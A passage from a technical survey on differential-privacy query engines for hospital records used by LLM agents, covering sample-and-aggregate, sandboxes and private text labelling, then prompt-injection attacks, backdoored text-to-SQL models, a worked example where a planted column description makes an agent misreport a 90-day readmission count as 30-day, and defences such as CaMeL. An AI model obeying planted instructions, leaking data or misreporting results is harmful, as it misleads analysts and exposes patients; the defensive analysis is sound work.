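Planning the questions in advance also helps. If each patient stayed on only one of twenty wards, removing a patient changes just one of the twenty counts, so the engine can release all twenty together at a total ε of 0.5. Twenty separate requests at the same accuracy would add 10 to the ledger. A hospital that always reports three age bands can request those bands directly instead of adding up noisy counts for single years. Planning works well for monthly reports, but the questions of an agent exploring the data are rarely fixed in advance.

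Error bars can prevent wrong conclusions, though they don't make an answer more accurate. At ε = 0.5, noise alone can make two counts differ by about 8, so a gap of 6 between two wards may be only noise. An agent that ignores the error bars could use up its budget investigating such gaps. Even an agent that respects them will find a false difference in about one of every twenty comparisons between equal groups.

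The remaining option is to release a differentially private synthetic dataset and let agents query it without limit. The hospital would use ε once, and the queries would need no validator, ledger or fixed response times. Agents could look at sample rows, read every error message and correct their queries after seeing the results, none of which is safe with the real records. The hospital would have to trust the software that generates the data, and the software's privacy guarantee would have to cover all of a patient's records together.

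However, the copy preserves some patterns better than others. PrivPetal is designed to preserve correlations between tables, but a rare combination of drug and diagnosis may disappear or appear too often. The copy can't be accurate for every possible count, because an attacker could then reconstruct the patients' records from the answers. Repeating a query gives the same error each time, and an ordinary count on synthetic rows doesn't include a margin of error. An agent that runs thousands of queries is also likely to find some patterns that exist only in the copy.

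The hospital can combine both methods, much as PIMENTO does. An agent could develop its queries on a synthetic copy made at ε = 1.6 and then send the most important ones to the engine. The remaining budget of 3.4 would cover six counts at ε = 0.5 each. The copy would help the agent catch translation errors, and the engine's answers would have known margins of error. For the ward with four patients, neither method is accurate enough, so someone with permission to see the exact records would have to answer.

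## Questions the query language cannot express

Some questions need more than filters, joins and counts. An agent may need to fit a curve to the patients' records with its own program, or an analyst may ask a question that requires reading the doctors' notes. The restricted language excludes both, because the engine can't work out the sensitivity of an arbitrary program or of a model's reading of a note. The engine can still limit each patient's influence by controlling which records go into each run and what comes out.

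### Sample-and-aggregate

Suppose an agent has written a program that fits a curve to patients' records and returns the age at which the yearly risk of a fall reaches 10%. The engine treats the program as a black box, which means that it supplies records, collects a number and never tries to understand the code. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, the full version of a 2007 paper, introduced a way to do this called sample-and-aggregate. Mohan, Thakurta and colleagues (2012), in *GUPT*, built a system around a simple form of it. With 10,000 patients, it would work as follows:

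1. The engine assigns each patient at random to one of 40 blocks, keeping all of a patient's records together. Each block has about 250 patients.
2. It runs the program separately on each block and gets 40 ages.
3. The agent has said that the answer lies between 40 and 90, so the engine changes any lower output to 40 and any higher one to 90.
4. It averages the 40 ages and gets, say, 71.3.
5. It adds Laplace noise and releases the result.

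If the blocks are T₁ to T_ℓ, f is the program and the stated range runs from a to b, the engine releases

$$\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\min\{b,\max\{a,f(T_i)\}\}+\mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\frac{b-a}{\ell\,\varepsilon}\right).$$

Removing one patient changes one block, so it changes one output by at most 50 years and the average by at most 50/40, or 1.25. At ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 1.25 and a 95% margin of about 3.7 years. These limits hold whatever the program does. A hostile program could return 90 if it found a certain woman's record and 40 otherwise. The average would then be 41.25 with her data and 40 without, and the noise is just large enough to mask that difference.

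Using more blocks reduces the noise but leaves fewer patients in each block. The noise margin would be 15 years with 10 blocks and less than 0.4 years with 400. But with 400 blocks, each would have only 25 patients, perhaps two or three of whom had fallen, and no program can fit a reliable curve to so few cases. Mohan and colleagues start with n^0.4 blocks for n patients, which gives the 40 used here. They also describe tuning the number on old records that no longer need protection, but a hospital may have none.

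The method works well when a small random sample gives nearly the same answer as the whole dataset. It fails for a program that looks for the largest bill, because most blocks don't contain it. Nissim and colleagues prove that their version can accurately release the centres of well-separated clusters. It combines the outputs using a more complex rule than averaging, and adds less noise when the outputs agree more closely.

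The stated range must not come from the exact data, for the same reason as the cap on bills. The program must also run on any subset of the patients, so it can't look up a particular record and crash if that record is missing.

### Privacy wrappers

Splitting the patients into blocks wastes much of the data if the program needs all of it. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2025) studies an alternative called a privacy wrapper. The wrapper runs the program on the full dataset and on versions with up to λ patients removed, then uses the results to produce a private answer. It must satisfy (ε, δ)-DP for every program and setting the analyst supplies, even if the setting is false.

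Linder and colleagues consider only removals because nobody could test every patient who might be added. Ignoring additions also helps with accuracy, since adding one patient with an absurd value could move an average by any amount, but removing a few from the actual data usually changes it little. If 1,000 hospital stays all lasted between 1 and 31 days, removing any 14 of them would change the average by at most 0.43 days.

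In the first of the two settings, the agent claims a sensitivity c. If the program's answer changes by at most c when one patient is removed from any version of the data that the wrapper tests, the wrapper returns the exact answer plus noise of scale proportional to c/ε, as it would if the engine knew the sensitivity. An earlier wrapper, TAHOE, needed noise larger by a factor of about ln(1/δ)/ε, which is roughly 14 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If the claim is false, the answer may be inaccurate or the wrapper may return none, but the patients' privacy is still protected.

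In the second setting, the agent states only a finite list of possible answers, and the wrapper detects the sensitivity itself. Its first step is to replace the program f with

$$g(x)=\max\{f(z): z\subseteq x,\ |z|\ge m\},$$

where x is the set of patients and m is a noisy number slightly below the size of x. Adding a patient only adds more subsets to choose from, so g can never fall. For each possible answer y, the wrapper can then work out how many patients it would have to remove before g dropped to y or below. That number changes by at most 1 when one patient joins or leaves, however wildly f behaves, so the wrapper can use it to select an answer privately. With high probability, the released answer lies between the lowest and highest values that f takes when up to λ patients are missing.

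The wrappers need a very large number of runs. For 10,000 patients, testing every way to remove up to two of them takes about 50 million runs. The theory requires a λ proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε, which is about 14 in the example above, and there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to remove 14 patients. Linder and colleagues also prove that no wrapper with comparable accuracy on all well-behaved programs can use far fewer runs. Sample-and-aggregate needs only 40 because it guarantees accuracy for a much smaller class of programs. It is the practical choice for a hospital, and the wrappers mainly show what is possible in principle.

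### The sandbox

Both methods assume that the program's only effect is the number it returns. Suppose the copy that finds the woman's record writes a file, and the other 39 copies read it and also return 90. The average then moves by 50 years instead of 1.25, and noise of scale 1.25 is too small to hide the change.

The engine therefore has to run every copy in a sandbox, a closed environment that starts from the same clean state each time. Each copy can see only one block of patients and has no network connection, shared storage or way to detect the other copies. The engine accepts one number within the stated range from each copy and discards everything else, including error messages and logs. As in Fuzz, the engine assigns a default value from the range to any block whose program crashes or runs past its limit, and it releases the final answer at a fixed time.

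Mohan and colleagues' system, GUPT, runs programs in isolated chambers of this kind, and they say it is secure against all side-channel attacks known at the time. The hospital must now also trust the sandbox, which is much larger and harder to check than a validator for a small query language. Haeberlen and colleagues' warning about hostile code on a shared computer also applies. The hospital should allow programs only for questions that justify this extra risk, and let agents debug them on invented patient records.

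### When the model writes the privacy code

In sample-and-aggregate, the engine adds the noise after the program finishes. An agent could instead write a complete differentially private analysis, with its own clipping, noise and budget accounting. If the hospital runs that code on the real records and releases the output unchanged, patients' privacy depends on the code being correct. The model is then inside the trust boundary, whether or not it is malicious.

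In *DPCheatSheet*, Chu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can write such code with ChatGPT's help. They asked six students with no experience of differential privacy and three experts to find product types with above-average error rates in an invented dataset. None of the novices produced a program that met the privacy settings they had stated. All three experts did, although ChatGPT's first attempts were wrong for them too. The novices could not tell what was wrong. One noticed that the noisy result was very close to the real one and asked whether it was protecting anybody.

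The researchers then tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without a person to guide it. They specified the privacy unit, the definition of neighbours and a total ε of 1, and asked for three kinds of analysis five times each. All 15 programs violated the requirement. One set the sensitivity of an average to 1 when a single person could shift it by up to 7. Another added noise to a total and then divided it by the exact count. A third used ε = 1 for each of seven product types, for a total ε of 7. When the researchers described the common mistakes with code examples and asked the model to check its work, it repaired all five programs that calculated averages but none of the other ten.

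Training helped people find mistakes. In a later study with 24 students, those who saw an expert's worked example and practised on faulty programs found 66.7% of the mistakes in two new programs, compared with 15.0% for those given a conventional introduction, which took about half as long. Five of the students later returned to write their own analysis with a model's help, and two produced valid programs. This is clear progress for beginners, but a hospital would need far better results before running such code on patients' records.

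### Models as judges of privacy claims

Newer models write better code, and the hospital could ask a second model to review it. *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 713 questions to measure how well models judge whether a described algorithm satisfies a stated differential privacy guarantee.

The 588 easier questions concern textbook methods, with noise that is either correct or too small. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 99.5% correctly. Most other models did well on the ordinary Laplace mechanism but much worse on closely related methods. One of these adds noise to several scores and reveals only which is the highest. It needs twice the usual noise here, but many models accepted the usual amount. GPT-5 was almost perfect on this method, while the other ten models scored between 36% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

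The other 125 questions come from research papers, often with one step, assumption or claim altered. GPT-5.5 did best, with an accuracy of 88.2% and an F1 score of 0.829. Judging from its precision and recall, it approved about one in ten of the false claims, which matters because an attacker who can submit many flawed programs needs only one approval.

Almost every model failed a question that can be illustrated with hospital data. Suppose the engine releases a count for each month, and no patient appears in two consecutive months. Is the total ε only that of a single count? It would be if each patient appeared in only one month, but a patient could appear in January, March and May, so the total is higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly once in five attempts, and the other leading models never did.

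Wang and colleagues tested the models without tools, and models released since would probably score higher. Supplying the relevant theorem improved results on the hardest questions. A model is therefore a useful extra reviewer, especially for finding mistakes. But if its approval is enough to release the output, the reviewer is inside the trust boundary as well. It would be better for the model to submit a formal proof with the code, so that the hospital could trust a small proof checker instead. Wang and colleagues note that such verification already exists but requires a lot of expertise and can't express every algorithm.

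### Counting what a model finds in text

Suppose an analyst asks how many patients stopped taking a drug because of side effects, and the answer appears only in the doctors' notes. A person or a program has to read the notes. PIMENTO converts text into tables before querying it, and a similar step can work here if the engine keeps each patient's data separate.

A model inside the engine reads all the notes about one patient and returns a label, 1 if she stopped because of side effects and 0 if she didn't. The engine erases everything the model has stored and moves on to the next patient. It then adds up the labels and releases only the noisy total. If g is whatever rule the model follows, the exact count is

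$$q(D)=\sum_{p}g(\text{notes}_p),\qquad g(\text{notes}_p)\in\{0,1\}.$$

Removing a patient removes one term, so the sensitivity is 1 for any g. A wrong label changes the count by 1. Instructions planted in a patient's notes can change only that patient's label. But if the model read several patients' notes together or remembered earlier ones, a single patient could change many labels.

The labelling model sees raw records, which the model that writes the queries must never see. The hospital has to run the two models separately and make sure that information from the labelling model reaches the other one only through the noisy counts. It also can't send the notes to an outside provider unless it trusts that provider with them.

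The total can still be badly wrong. Suppose 2,000 patients took the drug and 100 of them stopped because of side effects. If the model misses 10 of those and wrongly counts 5% of the other 1,900, the total is 185. At ε = 0.5, the engine would publish that figure with a margin of 6. Hospital staff should measure the model's error rates on hand-labelled notes before relying on such counts.

### Google's system for labelling private uploads

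Google uses this design to study how people use its AI features. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a voice recorder app, where a small open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts transcripts by topic. Each run processes a single upload, and the system then completely resets the model's internal state. Google receives only noisy totals for each topic.

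The system also has to protect users from Google itself. Phones encrypt their uploads, and the servers process them in trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that the server's operator can't look into. Before uploading, a phone checks which programs will be able to decrypt the data and which ε and δ they must enforce. Anyone can inspect the list of permitted programs.

The rules a phone checks don't specify the labelling prompt. Cheu and colleagues explain that the guarantee doesn't require proof of what the labelling step did, as long as it handled each upload separately. Even a prompt written to single out one person's upload would affect only that upload's contribution, which the noise covers.

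Choosing the contribution limits creates a subtler privacy problem. If a limit is missing, the system sets one automatically, for example at the 83rd percentile of the number of topics per upload. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Alice's upload falls under one topic or two. The attacker adds 82 fake uploads with one topic and 17 with two. Alice's upload then ranks 83rd of 100, so the limit equals her number of topics. The system prevents this by calculating the percentile with differential privacy. It uses a random part of the uploads for this step and the rest for the totals, so no upload uses the privacy budget twice.

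The system doesn't yet protect against side channels such as running time, memory access patterns and the length of encrypted data. Its privacy unit is a single upload, so someone who uploads every day has much weaker protection over a year than the stated ε indicates. Cheu and colleagues plan to let operators choose a larger unit, such as everything a user uploads in a week.

### Several labels per patient, and reports written from them

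One note may mention nausea, cost and a missed appointment. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) handles such notes with a fixed list of concepts, which must come from public or separate data. For each record, a model divides a total weight of at most 1 among a few of the concepts. The system then adds up each user's weights and, if the total exceeds a limit B, scales them all down in proportion.

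If a woman has twelve notes and B = 2, her total weight would shrink from 12 to 2. Removing her would then change the concept totals by at most 2 combined, so at ε = 1 the engine could add Laplace noise of scale 2 to every total, however long the list. Fifty separate counts at ε = 1 each would have used a total ε of 50.

The noisy totals for the leading concepts form a plan, which a second language model turns into a readable report. This model has no access to the records, so its text is post-processing and can't reveal more about the patients than the plan does. It could still write that nausea was more common than headaches when the plan shows the opposite. Razeghi therefore uses ordinary software to check the report's concepts, figures, comparisons and rankings against the plan and reject any report that doesn't match. The check can't find errors in the plan itself, such as those made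 by the labelling model.

A fixed list of categories misses anything its designers didn't expect. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) builds the categories partly from the data. One model reads the records and proposes categories, and the system keeps those whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. Another model adds likely categories from general knowledge, which helps recover rare ones that the threshold removed. The system repeats this within each category to get finer ones, classifies every record, and releases a synthetic table that analysts can query as often as they like.

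Building the categories uses privacy budget. With three attributes, such as symptom, test and treatment, and two levels of detail, each of the six steps gets a sixth of the budget for this stage, so the noise is about 2.4 times as large as it would be for a single step.

Chen and colleagues tested SHIP on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, by having an AI agent answer questions from the released table alone. Across several privacy budgets, the agent's accuracy on questions with definite answers averaged 12.7 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method. SHIP handles some questions badly, such as those about long sequences of changing topics, because a table of categories doesn't record the order of events. SHIP also protects single records, so the hospital would have to combine each patient's notes into one record.

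### Summaries that mix people's records

A simpler approach is to give a model many people's records and ask for a summary without private details. Clio, a system that Anthropic has used on millions of conversations with Claude, works partly this way. According to *Urania* (2025), a model summarizes each conversation without private information, and software then groups the summaries into clusters. Nothing limits how much one conversation can affect the result. If a summary mentions a rare disease only when a certain woman's notes are in the data, the ratio of the probability of that summary with her notes to its probability without them is infinite, even if the model has removed her name. One person's text could also contain instructions to reveal another's. Razeghi cites an attack, CLIOPATRA, in which planted conversations led such a pipeline to disclose sensitive information from someone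 else's conversation.

Urania, a system from Google, uses differential privacy both to group the conversations and to count the keywords in each group. The model that writes the summaries sees only the common keywords. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports that stronger privacy leaves fewer and less precise groups, which makes the summaries coarser. Even so, language models acting as judges preferred Urania's summaries to those of a simplified version of Clio in up to 70% of comparisons.

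Knop and Liu also tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular conversation was in the data. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference is small and the test used only one kind of attack, so the proof is much better evidence for Urania than this experiment. The proof covers single conversations, as Razeghi points out, so a person with many gets weaker protection.

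### What a guarantee for one answer omits

Analysts may also want written answers to questions about the notes. Retrieval systems find the documents most relevant to a question and give them to a model, which writes the answer. Some private versions use a form of sample-and-aggregate: they split the retrieved documents into groups, run the model on each group and choose each next word by a noisy vote among the groups. Their designers usually report an ε for one answer, and *From One Query to Many* describes what that figure omits.

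The first omission is the number of questions. A hundred answers at ε = 10 each add up to a total ε of 1,000. Better accounting hardly helps when each ε is so large, because even the best possible general bound is only slightly below 1,000.

The second is the number of documents per person. Most of these systems protect one document, but a patient may have many. With ε = 10 per document, the general bound for a patient with twenty documents is ε = 200. The δ grows even faster. If δ is 10⁻⁴ for one document, the same conversion gives about 2.2 for two, which guarantees nothing.

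The privacy guarantee must also cover everything the user sees besides the answer. Many retrieval systems show their sources so that users can check the text. But displaying a real note reveals that it exists, so the guarantee fails unless the probability of displaying that note is at most δ. Choosing the displayed notes at random doesn't solve this, because with a δ of one in a million, the system would almost never show any.

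Tests against attackers can make these guarantees look stronger than they are. At ε = 10, attacks on two of the systems scored between 0.45 and 0.53, about as well as guessing, but the guarantee permits a score of 0.99995. The low scores depend on the particular attack and documents, and a better attack might score much higher.

Two other approaches cover a whole series of questions. One is an individual privacy filter, which here drops each document once that document's privacy budget runs out. If a document can serve only one answer and a quarter of all questions need it, it has at least an even chance of being dropped within three questions. The other approach answers every question from a private synthetic copy of the notes, so the system can even show the synthetic notes it used as sources.

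## What a manipulated agent can still do

An attacker who takes over the model that writes the hospital's queries can't use the engine's answers to learn more about one patient than the privacy budget allows. But the attacker can mislead the analyst, collect facts about groups of patients, and leak any other data the model can access.

### How a model comes to misbehave

The simplest case is a hostile analyst who tells the model what to do. In the other cases the analyst is honest, and the attacker reaches the model through something it reads or through its training.

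In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in text that the model reads. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling how data reaches agents, explains why prompt injection is harder to stop. A database parses SQL by exact rules, so software can mark a user's text as data and the database won't run it. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data as clearly.

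*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can hide text in table cells, column comments and other descriptions of a database. In most of the paper's attacks, an outsider plants the text and an honest employee later triggers it by asking an ordinary question. In one example, the agent reads an instruction in a column comment to use revenue figures as stored, and another in a planted file to multiply them by 1.5. It has no rule for choosing between the two, so it follows the file and reports inflated revenue. The researchers found substantial vulnerabilities across the six systems they tested, including Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery.

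The hospital's model never sees patient records, so planting text in a record achieves little. But the model does read column descriptions, public documents, and the group labels in the engine's answers. The labels are safe if they come from a public list. If they come from the data, an attacker could register fake patients whose "diagnosis" is an instruction to the model. With the threshold of 14 from the earlier example, one fake patient would have a one in a million chance of getting the label released, and 14 would have an even chance.

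Finally, someone may have tampered with the model's training so that it behaves normally until a question contains a certain trigger. This is called a backdoor.

### Attacks on text-to-SQL systems

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of prompt injections that produce harmful SQL. The researchers built a job-listing website with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to databases. The chatbot could run any SQL command on any table.

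Researchers ran seven attacks 30 times each. The attacks deleted tables, changed records, extracted private data and got around restrictions written in the prompt. Two used text planted in a job listing. One made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs, and the other replaced a user's email address with the attacker's. Six attacks succeeded every time. The seventh, the false answer about jobs, always worked on a chatbot limited to one query per question, but worked 60% of the time on an agent that could send several.

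The attacks also worked on most of the other six models, although GPT-4 was harder to manipulate. Pedro and colleagues proposed four defences, including read-only database access and software that rewrites each query to cover only the rows a user may see. The hospital's engine goes further, because its query language has no commands for changing data or listing rows. An attacker could still make the model give a false answer.

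Backdoors are harder to notice. In *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small text-to-SQL models on partly poisoned data. In the most successful attack, with 4.47% of the training examples poisoned, the model wrote the attacker's SQL for 85.81% of the questions containing the trigger, while its accuracy on normal questions fell only from 61.5% to 60.9%. With 0.44% poisoned, the attack still worked 79.41% of the time, but accuracy on normal questions fell to 56.3%, which a careful user might notice. Two tools that check SQL for errors and poor style flagged none of the malicious queries.

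One of these backdoors removes the filter from a query, so on an ordinary database a question about patients with one allergy would return the names of all patients. The hospital's engine would instead return a noisy count of all patients, which is the wrong answer but reveals no more about any one patient than the right answer would. Other backdoors add a second command or a long delay, and the hospital's validator would reject both.

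### How often injections succeed now

The strongest recent models resist standard injections well. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 949 tasks with planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The paper warns that the zero does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large test.

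Attacks succeed much more often when they are revised after each failure. *IterInject* (2026) describes an attack that does this. Against four recent open-weight models, it succeeded in between 86 of 248 cases (GLM-5.1) and 237 of 248 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash), and 616 of the 635 total successes needed at least one revision. A hospital that tests its agent against a fixed list of known attacks will therefore probably underestimate the risk.

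### Which harms the engine prevents

| What the agent tries to do | What the engine does |
|---|---|
| Delete or change records | Rejects the query |
| Copy out patients' rows | Rejects the query |
| Combine many answers to expose one patient | Limits what the answers can reveal |
| Waste the privacy budget | Stops answering once the budget runs out, which also blocks other analysts |
| Ask a valid query that doesn't match the question | Answers it |
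| Give a false account of the answer | Nothing, because it has already released the answer |
| Collect facts about a large group | Answers with noise too small to hide them |
| Leak data from email, files or another database | Nothing, because that data never passes through it |

Injection often makes a model give false accounts. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents. Injections hidden in the source material succeeded 57.0% of the time, and those meant to make the model state something false succeeded most often. Showing the engine's number next to the model's sentence lets readers catch a changed figure, but not a false description of what was counted. For example, the model could correctly quote a count of 409 but say those patients had side effects, when the query counted everyone who received the drug.

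A manipulated agent can still reveal facts about groups, because differential privacy is meant to let analysts learn them. Suppose the hospital has treated 300 workers from a local factory, and 180 of them have lung disease. At ε = 0.5, the engine would release a count within about 6 of 180. An insurer who saw it could raise premiums for everyone at the factory, including workers who have never been to the hospital.

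The bound protects each worker's contribution to the count, which is at most 1. For k people together, the bound on the ratio of probabilities weakens from e^ε to e^(kε). A family of four would still have a total ε of 2, but for all 300 workers it is 150, which gives no protection. Lowering ε to 0.1 would widen the margin to 30, but the insurer would still learn that at least half of the workers are ill. Requiring a minimum group size doesn't help either, because the group is large.

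Someone at the hospital therefore has to decide which facts about groups an analyst may request. The validator can enforce the decision, for example by rejecting any query that combines employer with diagnosis, but it can't work out which combinations are harmful. If the privacy unit is the patient, doctors need protection too, because a count of complications among one surgeon's 200 patients reveals the surgeon's record almost exactly.

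### Ninety days instead of thirty

Suppose an analyst asks how many patients discharged in 2025 were readmitted within 30 days. The hospital discharged 6,000 patients, of whom 480 (8%) came back within 30 days and 870 (14.5%) within 90. A company that sells a home-care programme has planted a sentence in a column description, which says that the standard period for readmissions is 90 days. The model proposes this plan:

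```json
{
  "measure": "count_patients",
  "filters": [
    {"column": "discharge_year",      "op": "=",  "value": 2025},
    {"column": "days_to_readmission", "op": "<=", "value": 90}
  ]
}
```

The validator accepts it, as it would have accepted 30. Both versions count distinct patients, so both have a sensitivity of 1, need the same noise and use the same amount of budget. The engine releases 872 with a margin of 6, and the model writes that 872 patients were readmitted within 30 days. The analyst concludes that the readmission rate is almost twice the true rate, and the small margin makes the figure look reliable.

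The engine cannot detect a reason to reject the query, because it checks only the formal plan, and the model alone translated the analyst's English into that plan. Ordinary translation errors arise in the same way, but an attacker can choose an error that is plausible and serves a purpose.

### Remedies for a substituted query

The engine can describe the accepted plan to the analyst in a sentence, such as "Number of different patients discharged in 2025 and readmitted within 90 days." Fixed code fills in a template from the same checked plan that it uses to generate the SQL, so the model can't influence the wording. The description uses no privacy budget because it depends only on the query. The engine has to send it directly to the analyst's screen, since an agent that passed it on could change 90 back to 30. The analyst still has to notice the 90, and hospital staff must supply the column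 definitions behind the template.

Software can also look for mismatches. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a defence for agents that send messages and make payments. Before such an action, fixed code checks that the recipient, the amount and other key values appear exactly in the user's request. A similar check on the hospital's query would find that 90 doesn't appear in the question. CapLite exempts dates and times, so the hospital would have to extend the check to cover them.

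This check would reject even a correct query if the analyst had written "within a month". It would also accept a query for patients over 30 readmitted within 60 days if the question were about patients over 60 readmitted within 30 days, because both numbers appear in the question.

A query's description doesn't help if the agent can attach it to a different answer. For example, an agent could run the 30-day and 90-day queries and swap the results. The engine can prevent this by putting the query, its description, the answer and the margin in one digitally signed record, which the analyst's software checks. An agent could also run twenty queries and report only the one that suits an attacker, so the analyst should see a list of every query the agent ran for that question. The engine can produce this list from its ledger.

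If the analyst must approve the description before the query runs, rejecting a wrong query uses none of the budget. This works for a single question, but an agent might send dozens of queries. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the user about every step of a SQL agent's work as impractical, and warns that tired people approve unsafe actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests asking only about riskier actions. The hospital could ask for confirmation when the software finds a mismatch, or when someone intends to publish the answer.

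A second model, preferably from a different company, can translate the same question, and fixed code can compare the two plans, though not their results on the real records. If each model is wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1%. They will disagree on at least 18%, so the analyst will often have to choose between two plans. In practice, their errors are not fully independent, because models tend to misread the same vague questions. If both models read the planted column description, they may both write 90. The second model should therefore receive the question directly from the analyst and use descriptions that staff have checked.

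The description and the signed record should come first, because they need no extra model and their software is simple to check. The number check would catch the substitution in this example. A second translation is most useful for questions whose answers will affect important decisions.

### Data the agent gets elsewhere

Many agents can also read email, open files and send messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with one agent to query a database, one to send messages and one to coordinate. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. It did, but it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address because of an instruction planted in the database.

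If that database had been behind a differential privacy engine, the agents could have leaked only noisy statistics from it. But the engine wouldn't protect a message naming a patient and her drug in a shared inbox. A manipulated agent could forward the message unchanged, and the engine's ledger would record no privacy loss.

Access to the inbox also violates the privacy proof's condition that the model see no raw data, and the agent's choice of queries could then reveal what it has read. The hospital therefore shouldn't let an agent that reads patients' messages write queries for the engine. Agents that read messages and agents that write queries also need separate memories, since notes from one session can influence the next.

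Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced protection for an agent. It labels each piece of data, keeps the label when software copies or combines the data, and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. It was the only mechanism in their survey that covered both inferences across sessions and leaks from combining harmless pieces of data.

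### Separating planning from untrusted content

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They describe six designs that achieve this to different degrees. In the strictest, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In a looser one, the model writes a complete plan before it reads anything untrusted. In another, separate models each read one document and return a limited answer, such as yes or no.

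One proposed design for a SQL agent has the model write the query and the code that processes the results without ever seeing the results. Text planted in the database then can't reach the model, but the agent also can't judge whether the results answer the question or use them to decide what to ask next.

The hospital can avoid most of this loss. Its engine returns numbers and labels from public lists, which can't carry an attacker's instructions, so the agent can safely use them to plan its next query.

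CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, extends this approach to agents with many tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose a member of staff asks an agent to email the readmission count to the ward manager named in an attached memo:

1. A privileged model sees the request but not the memo, and writes a short program that gets the count, finds the address and sends the email.
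2. A quarantined model, which can't use any tools, reads the memo and returns an address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people who may read it.
4. Before the email goes out, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or blocks it.

An instruction in the memo can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the memo. But the instruction can make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The policy can then block the email, because the address came from an untrusted document and the person it belongs to isn't allowed to see the count.

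*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 injections succeeded in one set of tests with the policies switched off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it doesn't protect against a hostile analyst. Tallam and Miller add that it doesn't check the final answer, which may pass a planted instruction on to the reader. In the three-agent system, each agent ran CaMeL separately, without data policies. The leak still happened because the coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

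### What the protection costs

| Test | Measure | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, 5 commercial models | Successful attacks | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, 15 open-weight models | Successful attacks | 16.7% | 0.14% |
| Xu and colleagues, 15 open-weight models | Harmless tasks completed | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, 15 open-weight models | Tokens per task | 28,000 | 93,700 |
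| *ToolFence* (2026), Qwen3-max | Time per task | 6.3 seconds | 81.7 seconds |

Most of the open-weight models were small, and they often failed to write a program that would run. CaMeL reduces the success rate less for stronger models. On a separate set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating the channels between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and stopped the remaining attacks. The time comparison comes from the developers of a competing defence. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies information-flow control to agents that use a web browser, costs an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task with current models, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without it.

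Xu and colleagues also tested three defences in which the agent's own model writes the permissions, plans or limits that software then enforces. Attacks on these defences succeeded on 14, 13 and 11 of the 15 models. CapLite instead takes its rules from the tools' technical descriptions, and none of 13,935 attacks on it succeeded. It used 17,100 tokens per task but completed only 28.1% of the harmless tasks. These results support the hospital's decision to let the engine, not the model, calculate the sensitivity.

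CaMeL and differential privacy protect against different things. CaMeL can stop an agent from emailing a patient's record to a stranger, which the differential privacy engine can't do. But CaMeL wouldn't stop the two-count attack if an analyst were allowed to see exact counts. CaMeL's labels could also help the hospital meet a condition of the privacy proof, if a policy blocked any query that depended on text from patients' records.

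### Encrypting what the agent carries

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses encryption to control who can read the data that agents pass to each other. The first of its three levels has no protection and is meant for public information. At the second, software encrypts each item as it leaves the database, so that only people authorized to see that item can decrypt it. In one example, an agent confuses two employees, Aron and Aaron, and sends Aaron's salary to Aron's manager, who can't decrypt it.

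The third level allows calculations. By default, only someone allowed to see every input can read the result. Suppose Alice is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see both of those salaries, but she could work out from the one she received whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. AgentCrypt prevents this by encrypting the result so that only someone with access to all three salaries can read it.

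Under the default rule, hardly anyone could read an average over all of a hospital's patients. AgentCrypt therefore lets approved tools calculate certain statistics and release them to a wider group. These statistics are exact, so the two-count attack works again. Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge that a result can reveal information about its inputs, and name differential privacy as the natural complement.

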